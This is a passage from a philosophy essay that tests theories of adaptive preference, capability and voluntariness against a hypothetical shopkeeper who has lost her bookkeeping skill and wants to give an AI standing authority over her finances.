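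He illustrates this with an example from Roger Crisp's writing on advertising, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and suppose that they want it because it is nice. If someone tells them about the frames, they can no longer believe that this is the whole explanation, so they either find reasons of their own to want ice cream or disown the craving. Similarly, the fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he realised that he believes it only because he can't reach them. By contrast, someone who plans her character can know exactly why her wants are changing and carry on.

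This suggests testing Ines's wish by telling her the suspected explanation for it and seeing whether the wish weakens. Her actual request passes easily. She wants to hand over control because she can no longer judge the summaries, and saying so aloud does not weaken the wish. Suppose she had said instead that keeping one's own books is a waste of an intelligent person's time, and had begun to think so only when she could no longer keep them. If the opinion starts to look silly to her when someone points this out, it was probably sour grapes, but if she can still defend it, it now rests on her reasons.

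Colburn goes further and claims that adaptation is always covert. This is convincing for the fox, whose change of heart depends on a belief about the grapes, because it is hard to keep a belief after finding out that nothing supports it. It is less convincing when people stop caring about something. Ines might learn that she stopped minding who ran her finances because she could no longer run them, and still not mind. The explanation would remain correct after she learned it. She didn't plan the change, so it was not character planning either. Colburn would have to say that such quiet resignation is not adaptation in the sense that damages autonomy. Anyone who worries about long reliance on AI is likely to worry more about quiet resignation than about self-deception, so his repair may leave out the most important cases.

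### Prefer the AI to what?

The fable fits AI awkwardly. AI gave Ines a new option and at first took nothing away. Over the next three years she lost the ability to do the books well by herself, but she was glad not to use that skill and may not have missed it. The fox's wants adapt because it hurts to want grapes he can't have. Ines may never have felt any such frustration for a hidden process to relieve.

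Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, asks what a supposedly adaptive preference is a preference over. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she isn't talented enough to compose great music, and chooses philosophy. Writers on adaptive preferences often use cases like this one, but none of her preferences need have changed, since she always preferred philosophy to law. Her preference is adaptive only if she now prefers philosophy to music as well, and would do so even if she could become a great composer. Similarly, a fox who knows that the grapes it can't reach are sweet, and leaves to find other food, is just choosing the best option available.

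When Ines says she prefers standing authority, she might be comparing it with approving summaries she cannot assess, or with doing the accounts badly on her own. Those are the alternatives she has, and choosing the best of them does not make her preference adaptive. Her preference can be adaptive only if she would also choose standing authority over doing the accounts as well as she did three years ago, and only if losing that option changed her mind.

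Enoch also distinguishes options that are impossible from those that are only difficult or dangerous. If the fox could reach the grapes by a dangerous and exhausting climb, he could sensibly give up on them while still thinking them delicious. He would have learned what getting them would take. Ines could likewise get her old skill back with months of work. Enoch concludes that clean cases of adaptive preference are harder to find than one might have thought. For people who have come to rely on AI, the alternatives will mostly be difficult rather than impossible.

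People can also get used to a situation without coming to prefer it, so contentment alone does not show that their preferences have adapted. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on patients with a permanent colostomy, who wear a bag to collect their waste. They report being happier than they had expected, and happier than patients whose colostomy is temporary, but they would still prefer to live without one. Ines could likewise be happy with the AI and still want her old ability back.

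### Ines in numbers

Suppose the value to Ines of managing her own finances is the quality of the results, minus the effort, plus what she gets from being in charge. Three years ago these were 8, 3 and 3, so managing alone was worth 8 − 3 + 3 = 8. Leaving it to the AI was worth 7, so in a normal year she would have done the work herself. Perhaps she first used the AI in a busy season, when the effort would have risen to 5 and managing alone would have been worth only 6. That was a sensible decision, but she didn't go back when the season ended, and her skill began to fade.

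Today her unaided work has a quality of 4. Managing alone is now worth 4 − 3 + 3 = 4, and the AI is still worth 7, so she chooses the AI. Her wants haven't changed. Being in charge is still worth 3 to her, but that isn't enough to make up for bad accounts.

The same thing can happen to her wish to give the AI standing authority. Suppose the 7 is the value of letting the AI decide everything. Approving its summaries each month subtracts 1 for time and bother. A summary she can judge adds 1.5, because she catches mistakes and has a real say, while one she cannot judge adds nothing. With her old skill, supervising the AI is worth 7.5, so she ranks managing alone first (8), supervision second and standing authority last (7). Without the skill, supervision is worth 6, and her ranking reverses to standing authority, supervision, managing alone, although she values nothing differently.

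This seems to violate Elster's condition on reversals only because the name of an option stayed the same while its outcome changed. "Doing it myself" used to mean producing good accounts, and now it means producing bad ones. If the options are described by their outcomes, Ines's ranking hasn't changed. She has always preferred good accounts of her own to the AI's, and the AI's to bad accounts of her own.

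The restoration test is whether the wish to hand over control would remain if the person regained the lost skill without time or effort. For Ines as described, it would not. If her quality returned to 8, managing alone would be worth 8 again and she would drop the AI. Her wish therefore depends on a lost option, and the problem is with her abilities rather than her preferences.

But her wants might have changed as well. Suppose being in charge is now worth 0 to her. With the skill back, managing alone comes to 8 − 3 + 0 = 5, so she stays with the AI. She also stays if she still values being in charge at 3 but has discovered that the AI is better than she thought and is really worth 9. Elster's idea about reversal adds the possibility that she stopped caring about being in charge when she lost the skill and would care again if she regained it.

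| What changed besides the skill | Alone now | AI now | Alone with skill back | AI with skill back | Choice with skill back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | Alone |
| She stopped caring about being in charge, permanently | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | AI |
| She stopped caring, but would care again | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | Alone |
| She learned that the AI is worth 9 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 9 | AI |

All four versions of Ines choose the AI today. If the skill came back, two would switch: one who wanted the same things all along, and one whose wants came and went with the skill. The other two would stay, one because she had learned something true about the AI, and the other because she had lost interest in running her own affairs without learning anything. Whether Ines switches or stays therefore doesn't show what happened to her wants, so Elster's idea that adaptation reverses and learning lasts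 is not a reliable guide.

Real cases are also likely to mix learning and adaptation. Suppose Ines has learned that the AI is worth 7.6 rather than 7, and the value she places on being in charge has fallen from 3 to 2.5. Even if she regained her skill, managing alone would be worth only 7.5 to her, so she would stay with the AI. With only one of these changes, she would switch back. Her staying depends on both learning and adaptation, so it makes no sense to ask which one explains it.

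### Finding the explanation

Telling adaptation from learning requires knowing why a person's wants changed. Some of the evidence is fairly ordinary, such as timing. If Ines stopped caring about being in charge in her first month with the AI, the later loss of her skill cannot be the cause. She might have got used to the convenience, or found that she had never cared much. Mongin draws a related distinction between wants that depend on a person's situation and wants that depend on her options. Elster's example of the first is a man who wants to be in Paris whenever he is in London and in London whenever he is in Paris. His options are the same in both cities, because he can always leave.

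It also matters how far the change extends. Ines may have become indifferent to control over her accounts and investments but still insist on choosing her own suppliers, which she does well. That would suggest that her indifference is limited to things she can no longer manage well. If she has lost interest in managing things in general, age or tiredness may be a better explanation. If she has learned something, she should be able to say what it was. For example, she might remember that in its first year the AI found a deduction she had missed for a decade, and that she could still check it was right. She should also trust the AI less if it starts making errors she can still notice.

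Elster's remark that adaptation overshoots offers another clue. If Ines once liked doing her books and now finds the idea contemptible, she has changed her mind by more than her situation requires. Mongin regards this as one of the places where Elster comes closest to a testable claim, but he notes that Elster gives no test and that real cases mix deliberate and hidden changes.

Mongin has a more technical objection to the other half of the remark, that adaptation downgrades what a person can't have and planning upgrades what she can. Ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, so it can't express the difference. Suppose Ines has her skill back, and the value of managing alone falls from 8 to 5 while the AI stays at 7, which puts the AI ahead by 2. If managing alone stays at 8 and the AI rises from 7 to 10, the AI is again ahead by 2. She makes the same choice with the same strength of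 preference in both cases. Only what she says or feels about the two options could reveal which value changed.

### Paying to get the skill back

In the restoration test, Ines gets her skill back without retraining. In reality she would have to retrain, and this can make it reasonable to keep the AI even if she fails the test. Suppose that none of her wants has changed, so that managing alone would be worth 1 more each year than the AI (8 rather than 7), and that retraining means a one-time loss of 5. She breaks even after five years. If she sells the shop after three, retraining leaves her 2 worse off. If she keeps it for ten, she is 5 better off. These sums count future benefits as much as present ones. If she discounts the future by 10% a year, she needs a little over seven years to break even.

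So Ines may be right to stay, even if she would switch back with no relearning to do. Enoch makes the same point about the fox and the dangerous climb. The restoration test shows how the effort of relearning affects her choice, but not that she should make that effort or that anything is wrong with her decision not to.

However, the arrangement she is asking for would raise the cost of going back. If undoing standing authority adds 4 to that cost, she needs nine years rather than five to break even, which moves her further from the option she would choose if going back were free. The arrangement may still be worth it, but she should count the increase, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear when she compares this year's accounts with last year's.

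Waiting also makes her skill harder to recover, if it continues to fade. Three years ago she could have kept it with little effort, perhaps by doing the books herself every third month. If she had compared only the AI's 7 with her own 6 in that busy season, she would have left out the later burden of 5. She might have made the same choice with the 5 included, but this burden comes from starting to rely on the AI, and people can avoid it much more easily at the beginning.

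### When the changed wants survive reflection

It is hardest to say whether anything is wrong with Ines's preference if she has permanently stopped caring about being in charge. In this case, she stopped caring because she lost her skill, she has learned nothing new about the AI, and she stays with it even when the skill returns.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on. Enoch quotes his definition of an adaptive preference as one "regimented in response to an agent's set of feasible options". This is broader than Elster's definition, because it doesn't require the preference to form without the person's awareness. Bruckner's test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. If she would, its origin is no reason to dismiss it. He would accept Ines's new preference if she thought it over and decided that her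 old pride in doing her own books was mostly vanity, and that she would rather spend her evenings with friends.

Enoch agrees that adapting is often a very good idea, since chasing what one cannot have is useless. But he thinks that adaptive preferences are usually irrational in some way, even when they are useful. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, Ines may have a good reason to stop caring about being in charge, because caring now only upsets her, but that does not show that being in charge is worth any less. Enoch thinks that adaptive preferences fall short of full autonomy when injustice helped to cause them. Nobody has treated Ines unjustly, so his view does not imply that her preference would be less her own.

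Bruckner's standard seems right for someone who can still see clearly what she has given up. But people reflect using their current values. If three years of reliance have reduced the value Ines places on being in charge to 0, she will use that 0 when she considers whether the change was good, and she will probably approve of it. A more complete change therefore meets the standard more easily.

The restoration test seems to avoid this problem by consulting an Ines who has her skill back, but her judgment may be different without being better. People tend to enjoy what they are good at, so retraining could make her care about being in charge again simply because she would be good at it. Teaching someone the violin will often make music matter more to her, but that doesn't show that her earlier indifference was a distortion. If the restored Ines values being in charge at 3 and the present Ines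 values it at 0, the restored Ines's ability to reconcile a bank statement does not settle which of them is right.

On other matters the restored Ines does know better. She could check the AI's work and might find that it is worth 6, not the 9 she had believed. If she then switched back, she would be acting on new information, and the present Ines would have reason to listen. This suggests that the test should give the restored Ines's judgment extra weight on how good the accounts are, but not on how much it should matter to a person to do them herself.

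Another problem is that, outside an experiment with real retraining, we can apply the test only by asking Ines to predict what she would want if she could do the work as well as before. Mongin has doubts about theories that require people to value options they cannot have. It is reasonable to suppose that shoppers can rank goods they can't afford, but he is less sure that this extends to whole ways of life that nobody has tried. Railton's colostomy patients had misjudged how happy they would be in a condition they had not yet lived with. Ines is better placed than they were, because she ran her own finances for years and can remember what it was like. A younger shopkeeper who had used an AI from the day she opened would have no such memory. She would have to imagine acquiring a skill she had never had, along with whatever interests and pride usually come with it, so there is not much reason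 to trust her answer in either direction.

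## Nussbaum's account and the abilities a person should keep

Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), focuses mainly on what a person wants, whereas Elster focused on how the want came about. She thinks some things matter so much in a human life that we can't justify leaving a person without them by saying she is content. If the ability to run one's own affairs is one of those things, Ines may have lost something important even if she no longer minds.

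### Three cases from India

Nussbaum builds her account around women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were bad but part of a woman's lot, and did not think of herself as having a right that he was violating. She eventually left, and now helps other women report abuse to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. She didn't protest, or object when her husband spent his wages on himself and left her to support the children. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme reached them. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health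 visitor.

Nussbaum asks which preferences should guide a country's choice of basic political principles, such as those in a constitution. Subjective welfarism counts all existing preferences equally. This respects people, but it implies that the women in Andhra Pradesh did not need clean water until they began to ask for it. Platonism, as Nussbaum uses the word, gives preferences no weight and relies on independent arguments about what is good. A platonist can easily criticise injustice, but has to treat it as irrelevant that the women were happy with the changes and would not go back. Nussbaum looks for a position between the two.

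Some economists tried to repair welfarism by counting only the preferences people would have if they were better informed. One of them, John Harsanyi, counted those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and was in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Nussbaum replies that nobody can say which state of mind that is without relying on values. She describes poor women in Gujarat who watched videos of women like themselves doing unfamiliar work and became confident enough to try it. This change looks like progress. It would not look like progress if the videos had taught them to stay indoors and expect beatings, even though their preferences would have changed just as much. The restoration test also relies on values, because anyone who uses it assumes that the skilled Ines is the better judge.

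The economist Amartya Sen, who originated the capability approach that Nussbaum develops, gives an example of how little contentment can reveal about how well off someone is. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers called it ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows tended to be worse off in health and nutrition. A government that gave medical care to whoever complained most would have favoured the men. Nussbaum adds that the opposite can also happen, since people who are used to being looked after may be unusually unhappy when it stops. This may be the more relevant warning for users of AI. If Ines had to do her own books for a month, her misery might be due more to having had them done for her for the last three years than to the work itself.

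### What the list is for

Nussbaum does not think adapting is always bad. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off, and she herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. She thinks these cases have the same structure as the fox and the grapes, so Elster's account cannot explain why giving up these wishes is harmless but giving up hope of political equality under feudalism is bad. Her explanation is that people have a right to political equality but not to a career in opera, and it depends on a theory of what people are entitled to.

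Nussbaum's own theory is a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. A capability is being able to do or be something, and a functioning is actually doing or being it. If people have grown used to lacking something on the list and prefer to go without it, she gives that preference no weight in choosing political principles, but she does give weight to an equally habitual preference for having it.

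People's wants still partly influence what goes on the list. Nussbaum gave property rights little prominence until she heard how much women in India cared about owning land in their own names. People who gain the capabilities on the list do not want to lose them, and she takes this as evidence for the list too. Women who learn to read, for example, are glad they did and would not choose to become illiterate. She is less confident about including a relationship with animals and nature, because people who get used to nature can also get used to living without it.

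Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and let each person choose their functionings. Everyone should be able to eat well, but someone who wants to fast may do so. She thinks forcing people to live in a particular way, even a good one, fails to respect them. One of her examples is Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed making all women in Pakistan wear one.

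### What Ines can no longer do

When Ines stopped doing her accounts, she gave up only what Nussbaum calls a functioning, the activity itself. She still had the capability to do them, just as a person who fasts may still be able to eat. Now she has lost that capability too.

Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, explains Nussbaum's three levels of capability with the example of reading. Nearly every child is born with the potential to learn to read, which is a basic capability. A child who has learned to read has an internal capability. She has the full, or combined, capability only if she also has books. Ines still has the potential to do accounts, and she has the receipts, but she has lost the internal capability, so not doing her accounts is no longer a choice.

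Capability and functioning are harder to keep apart when an ability fades without use. A woman who fasts for a week can still eat afterwards, but Ines has to do some bookkeeping now and then to keep the capability. Nussbaum herself cites Mill's view that people develop their mental powers, like their physical ones, only by using them. A government or an AI trying to protect Ines's capability would therefore have to press her to practise, which is the sort of pressure Nussbaum hoped to avoid by leaving functionings to choice.

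How one describes Ines's loss also matters. She can no longer reconcile a bank statement, but she is better able than ever to have accurate accounts. Most people can't grow their own food, and nobody concludes that they lack the capability to be well nourished. Nussbaum's list is general enough that people can have many of the capabilities on it with other people's help, and presumably with a machine's.

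Two items on the list seem relevant to Ines. One is practical reason, which Nussbaum describes as being able to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on the planning of one's life. Ines can still decide that she wants to retire at sixty and never open a second shop. But reflecting critically on a plan includes finding out whether it is working, and she cannot tell whether her savings will last or whether her funds are riskier than she would like. Her practical reason is generally intact, but she can't apply it to her finances, on which much of her plan depends.

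The other capability is control over one's environment, which includes being able to hold property. Nussbaum values property partly because it strengthens a person's bargaining position and sense of self. Under standing authority, Ines would still own all her property but would decide almost nothing about it. It is unclear whether this would count as losing the capability, because Nussbaum was thinking of women whom law or custom kept from owning land, whereas Ines would have chosen to give up control.

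Neither item requires Ines to do the accounts herself. Suppose an independent accountant checked the AI's work once a year and explained in plain words whether her savings were on course. Ines would know no more bookkeeping, but she could again judge her plan and change it. So she has most reason to keep the ability to find out how her finances are going and respond. She can do that without bookkeeping skills as long as she has someone to ask and the power to act on the answer. Giving the AI standing authority would take away much of that power.

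### Bookkeeping, finding one's way and medical decisions

Bookkeeping is a poor candidate for the list. If people who gain a central capability don't want to lose it, bookkeeping seems unlike reading, because many shopkeepers learn to do their books and are delighted to stop.

Similarly, someone who follows her phone's directions everywhere may lose the ability to read a map or remember a route. But that skill served a capability on Nussbaum's list, being able to move freely from place to place, and the phone probably expands that capability by letting her visit more places than she would have dared to before. The loss would be more serious if she became afraid to leave the house whenever her phone had no signal.

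Medical judgement, like managing Ines's finances, involves both technical work and personal choices. Few patients could ever read a scan, so a patient who lets an AI read hers gives up no ability. But whether three more months of life are worth a harsh treatment depends on what she wants to do with those months. If she had left such decisions to an AI for so long that she no longer knew how to weigh them, she would have lost part of her practical reason without losing any technical skill.

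The list of central capabilities may also change. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, argues that these capabilities depend on what people can reasonably expect, which varies with technology and social conditions. People five hundred years ago could not expect the health care that people can expect now, so justice did not require it. By the same reasoning, being able to do accounts unaided may matter less once good automated bookkeeping is common. Few people now need to know how to dig a well, but they still need to know when water isn't safe to drink. Similarly, knowing when accounts are unreliable may become more important as fewer people can do them.

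### Comfortable users and private requests

The women in Nussbaum's cases had very little, in large part because of injustice. Ines owns a shop and has savings, and nobody wronged her.

Terlazzo points out that Nussbaum never says whether a preference must come from deprivation to count as adaptive, and finds a problem either way. If it need not, then a well-off person who thinks carefully and rejects something on Nussbaum's list has an adaptive preference, and can't be treated as an authority on her own good. If it must, then a rich woman and a poor woman may hold the same view after equally careful thought, and only the poor woman's view is suspect. On Terlazzo's reading of Nussbaum, the poor woman can remove that suspicion only by changing her mind.

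Begon avoids this problem by treating a preference as an unreliable guide to what people are owed if the person formed it without at least a minimum level of the central capabilities. The person must have had these opportunities but need not value them. A preference for a life with few possessions is therefore a more reliable guide when it comes from a member of a religious order who had other options than when it comes from a woman in a patriarchal society who never had them. By this standard, Ines's preference is a better guide than that of a shopkeeper who has used an AI since the day she opened her shop, however rich that shopkeeper is.

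Ines's case also differs from that of the women in India because Nussbaum discusses the women in order to choose political principles, whereas Ines is making a private request. Begon distinguishes two kinds of adaptive preference. A well-being adaptive preference is a poor guide to the person's own interests and is usually irrational, like the fox's. A justice adaptive preference is a poor guide to what people are entitled to, but it may be rational. A hungry widow who gives her food to her children may be doing the best she can for herself and for them, but it doesn't follow that widows are entitled to less food.

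Nussbaum's argument mostly concerns justice. It would apply directly if a government stopped teaching people to manage money because users of AI said they didn't miss it. But Ines isn't proposing a rule for anyone else. Nussbaum also says that a just state should protect areas of life in which people may make ignorant and hasty choices, so long as they don't harm others. A government that followed her theory would probably let Ines do as she likes with her accounts.

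Nussbaum's theory does give some reason for concern about what Ines wants. It protects people's freedom to use a capability or leave it unused, and Ines is asking for an arrangement that would leave her with less of a capability. The concern should be greater the harder the arrangement is to undo and the more of her life depends on it. Handing over every decision about her retirement might matter a good deal, while handing over the bank statements for good would hardly matter.

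### Reasonable bargains

Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that Nussbaum has misread her own cases. Baber defines preferring something as being disposed to choose it after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. A person can prefer something in this sense without longing for it or even having thought of it. On this view, Vasanti always ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second and homelessness last. She stayed because she believed a home without beatings was not available. Her belief was reasonable, but it was mistaken, since her family took her back when she left. Jayamma would gladly have taken a better job, but she saw no prospect of one and spared herself the frustration of wanting it. The women in Andhra Pradesh found out that better conditions were possible.

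People took better options once they became available, which suggests to Baber that they had preferred those options all along. She contrasts these people with the hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, who became attached to their captors and defended them even after being free to leave. The hostages' preferences had changed, and she thinks such cases are rare.

This fits the version of Ines whose wants never changed. Baber concludes that poor women need better options, and that satisfying their preference for the least bad one is not enough. A better option would help Ines too. In the earlier figures, supervising the AI was worth 6 to her and giving it standing authority was worth 7. If the AI wrote summaries she could judge without knowing bookkeeping, supervision would be worth 7.5, and she would no longer want to give it up.

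Baber objects that Nussbaum speculates about what Jayamma thought of her rights, but Baber also infers what Jayamma would have chosen. Baber's definition of preference makes this inference too easy, because it counts knowledge of other moral codes as relevant information. If a woman learns that people elsewhere think it wrong to beat a wife, she may come to want things she did not want before. It is hard to say whether she has discovered an old preference or formed a new one.

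The disagreement matters most in the version of the case where Ines has permanently stopped caring about being in charge and would keep the AI even if she got her skill back. By Baber's measure she is getting what she prefers, so she would be no better off in charge. Nussbaum can say that Ines has lost something anyway, but only if what she lost matters whether or not she wants it. That is hard to believe about bookkeeping, but easier to believe about the ability to tell whether her plans for her own life are working.

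### Does the history matter?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), argues that if something is wrong with the preferences in these cases, adaptation is not the reason. A second shopkeeper might have kept all her skills, always hated bookkeeping, and want to give the AI the same standing authority as Ines does. If the arrangement would be bad for Ines because she could not stop the AI from losing her savings, it would be bad for the other shopkeeper for the same reason. If it would be fine for the other shopkeeper, how Ines came to want it does not seem enough to make it bad for her.

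Nussbaum can accept most of this, since she uses her list to judge preferences by their content. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks it is enough to show that Ines has adapted. Her history can still be evidence, because if she enjoyed running her finances until she lost the ability, she might enjoy it again, so it is worth asking her. That reason doesn't apply to someone who always hated it.

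Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development and feminism, keeps a standard of flourishing but wants people to apply it through dialogue. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she treats a conflict between someone's preference and her basic flourishing as a reason to look further. An aid worker who notices such a conflict should find out how the woman sees her situation and what she gains by accepting it. Begon credits Khader with the point that the widows' acceptance of hunger may have been reasonable, given how little chance they had of changing anything.

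Asking Ines why she wants to hand over the accounts could change how her request looks. She might say she wants her evenings free to train an apprentice, which would be a good reason. Or she might admit she dreads what she would find if she looked at them closely, in which case a clear explanation of her finances might help her more than an arrangement that lets her never look.

Terlazzo doubts that dialogue is enough, because people deserve both to be free to act on their convictions and to be recognised as authorities on their own good. A questioner who has already decided what flourishing requires may give Ines the freedom without the recognition, because he will think her mistaken until she agrees with him, however carefully she explains herself. Terlazzo would rather use lists like Nussbaum's to identify circumstances that often prevent people from working out what they want. If someone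 still holds the same view in better circumstances and after careful thought, others should stop calling it adaptive. This seems the better approach to Ines's case, provided that she gets those better circumstances, such as a clear account of her finances and time to think about it.

### When outsiders discount contented people

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that Nussbaum's theory insults disabled people. As Begon reports the argument, Nussbaum's list includes bodily health and the use of the senses, so her theory implies that a disabled life lacks something central and that anyone who says she is happy with such a life has an adaptive preference. But many disabled people value their lives as they are, and Barnes thinks their testimony is as reliable as what people say about their own sex or sexuality.

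Begon agrees that dismissing them would be wrong, but denies that the capability approach has to do so. Being able to use one's senses need not mean using all five, and a deaf person who signs can communicate perfectly well. When deaf people lack education or work, it is often because others designed schools and workplaces for hearing people. Begon treats chronic pain and severe paralysis differently, since they take away central capabilities however society is arranged. If someone in constant pain said that freedom from pain was not important to a good life, Begon would not let this decide what everyone else is owed. But she would not call the person irrational, or a poor judge of his own interests.

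The line between these two groups can move. Someone who can't walk lacks mobility without a wheelchair but has it with one, if the buildings she needs are accessible. An AI can do the same for other abilities. A blind shopkeeper might have an AI read her bank statements aloud, and a man with a severe difficulty with numbers might be able to run a shop only because an AI does the accounts. Both depend on AI more than Ines does, yet neither has lost a capability by using it. Their alternative was to rely on a relative or have no shop, though an outsider may assume it was to do the work unaided.

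The restoration test is misleading here. The man never had the skill, so there is nothing to restore. The blind shopkeeper might say she would stop using the AI if she could see, but that would show only that the AI is useful to her because she is blind, not that she has talked herself into wanting it.

An impairment does not make every request harmless, though. A wheelchair that chose its user's destinations would move her around without giving her much freedom. The blind shopkeeper who hears the figures and makes the decisions is in control. If she gave the AI standing authority and stopped hearing the figures, she would be in the same position as Ines.

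The man's case is closer to Ines's as it stands, because neither of them can judge the accounts. If it is acceptable for him to rely on an AI that explains itself in words and that he can replace, it should be acceptable for her too. If standing authority is worrying in her case, it is worrying in his for the same reasons, and his impairment adds no reason to doubt what he says he wants. His impairment does make the terms of the arrangement more important, because Ines could relearn bookkeeping in a few months if the service closed or tripled its price, and he might never be able to. He therefore has more reason than she does to keep a second provider or an accountant available, but no more reason to use the AI less.

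## Whether a choice made from dependence is voluntary

A person can want something for her own reasons and still have no real choice about it. In *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions*, Colburn (2013) argues that most people who decide to die are in this position. He sees little reason to think they deceive themselves about why they want to die, so their wish is not usually adaptive. But most of them choose death to escape untreatable pain or complete dependence on others, and he thinks a decision is not voluntary if someone makes it because nothing else is acceptable.

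The reverse can also happen. Suppose Ines came to despise bookkeeping only because she could no longer do it, and she doesn't realise this. Her preference is adaptive. But if several good accountants nearby would take the work at a fair price, and nobody is pressing her, it is hard to say what forces her to choose the AI. Deciding whether her choice is voluntary therefore requires a separate test, and philosophers disagree about what it should be.

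### Feinberg's list

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg lists everything that can count against voluntariness for any moral or legal purpose. A perfectly voluntary chooser is competent. Nobody threatens her, exploits a much stronger bargaining position or manipulates her through hypnosis or subliminal suggestion. She has no false beliefs about the facts or the likely results of her options. She is not tired, drunk, in pain, overcome by emotion or short of time. Feinberg doesn't think anyone should have to meet this standard, since most people could remember few choices that did. Some of the conditions are also absurd in particular cases. For example, taking an aspirin for a headache would not be perfectly voluntary, because the person is in pain.

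Most of the items on this list do not apply to Ines. She is competent, calm and in no hurry, and nobody has threatened her. Whether the AI or the company behind it encouraged her dependence is a separate question. But two of the items come close to describing her.

One is choosing a lesser evil to avoid a greater one, as a ship's captain does when he throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Ines might be giving up control to avoid ruinous accounts. But she doesn't regard giving up control as an evil. Feinberg adds that someone whose options are all bad can still choose among them as voluntarily as the circumstances allow.

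Ignorance of the likely consequences can also make a choice less voluntary. Ines can't tell a good fund from a bad one, so she can't foresee much of what the AI will do to her savings. Feinberg follows Aristotle in distinguishing a choice made in ignorance from a choice made because of it. If a full explanation of the funds would not change Ines's mind, her ignorance is not why she chose as she did. Feinberg also points out that if every false belief about the future made a choice involuntary, nobody could voluntarily place a losing bet. Unlike the man who sprinkled arsenic on his eggs, Ines knows that she is missing something. She knows she can't judge funds, and that is partly why she wants the AI to do it.

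Loss of skill is not on the list. Tiredness and drink also reduce what a person can do, but they are temporary and can cloud judgement about almost anything, whereas Ines's loss is lasting and limited to one subject.

Another of Feinberg's examples shows why choices made from dependence are hard to classify. A prisoner has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence. The authorities offer to cut the sentence to ten years if he spends twelve months as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment, and he agrees. By the standards of ordinary life he had little choice, because the prospect of staying in prison put almost as much pressure on him as a gunman would. If we take his imprisonment as given, he may have chosen voluntarily, so long as nobody drugged his food, threatened him with a beating or lied about the danger. Feinberg accepts both descriptions and thinks the right one depends on why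 we are asking.

Ines's lost skill could likewise count as pressure on her or simply as part of her circumstances. To decide whether an agreement should have legal effect, Feinberg normally compares the person with someone in ordinary, unrestricted conditions. The comparison counts against the prisoner's consent, but much less against Ines's, because being unable to do one's own accounts or choose one's own funds is quite ordinary. Most clients of accountants and fund managers are in the same position, and nobody thinks their instructions are forced.

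Feinberg also asks little about where a person's values came from, unless someone manipulated her. He suggests that in most contexts a choice is voluntary if it faithfully expresses the chooser's settled values, and he treats many tastes and acquired loyalties as given. If Ines had permanently stopped caring about being in charge, giving up control would express her settled values.

### A standard that rises with the stakes

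Hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary, so Feinberg needs a standard for what is voluntary enough. His standard rises with the size of the possible harm, its likelihood and the difficulty of undoing it. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, a friend may tell him but may not grab his arm. A one-in-five chance of serious injury calls for a lower standard than an even chance.

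The standard does not rise just because a choice looks foolish. If it did, the test would depend partly on other people's opinions about which risks are worth taking. An adviser might tell Ines that a yearly check by an accountant would leave her evenings almost as free and her savings much safer. If she hadn't known this, her choice was less voluntary than it seemed. But if she hears it and still prefers standing authority, a soft paternalist has to accept her answer, unless it is so bizarre that it suggests she is not in her right mind.

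These rules set different standards for the two halves of Ines's request. If the AI misclassifies an expense, she may have to pay a small penalty and correct the tax return, so a low standard is enough, and she easily meets it. If the AI puts most of her savings into a fund that collapses two years before she retires, she may never recover, so the investments call for a higher standard.

At that level, Feinberg thinks knowing the danger as a bare fact may not be enough. His example is someone about to start taking heroin, who might need to talk to advanced addicts before he understands what he is risking. Ines has had three years of summaries in which, as far as she could tell, nothing went wrong. She knows that funds can collapse, but she may never have thought seriously about what she would do if hers did.

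Feinberg also lets people presume that a choice is not voluntary if hardly anyone in their right mind would make it, as when a man is about to chop off his own hand. Ines's request is far less strange, since some respondents in the survey of delegation also wanted an AI to handle personal finance entirely. Any reason to examine her choice closely must therefore come from what she could lose.

### When nothing else is acceptable

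Dependence matters more directly on the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti's account in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). She holds that a choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative, even if nobody has threatened or misled her. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells Olsaretti's illustration. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave and is free to, since nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy is not free to leave her city, which has a fence that nobody can get through, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there.

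Olsaretti considers an alternative unacceptable if it falls below an objective minimum, for example by leaving the person without food or shelter. The person's own tastes don't set this minimum. If they did, Colburn points out, a man who considered champagne the only acceptable drink would count as forced to drink it. Colburn adds that an option does not become unacceptable just because another is far better.

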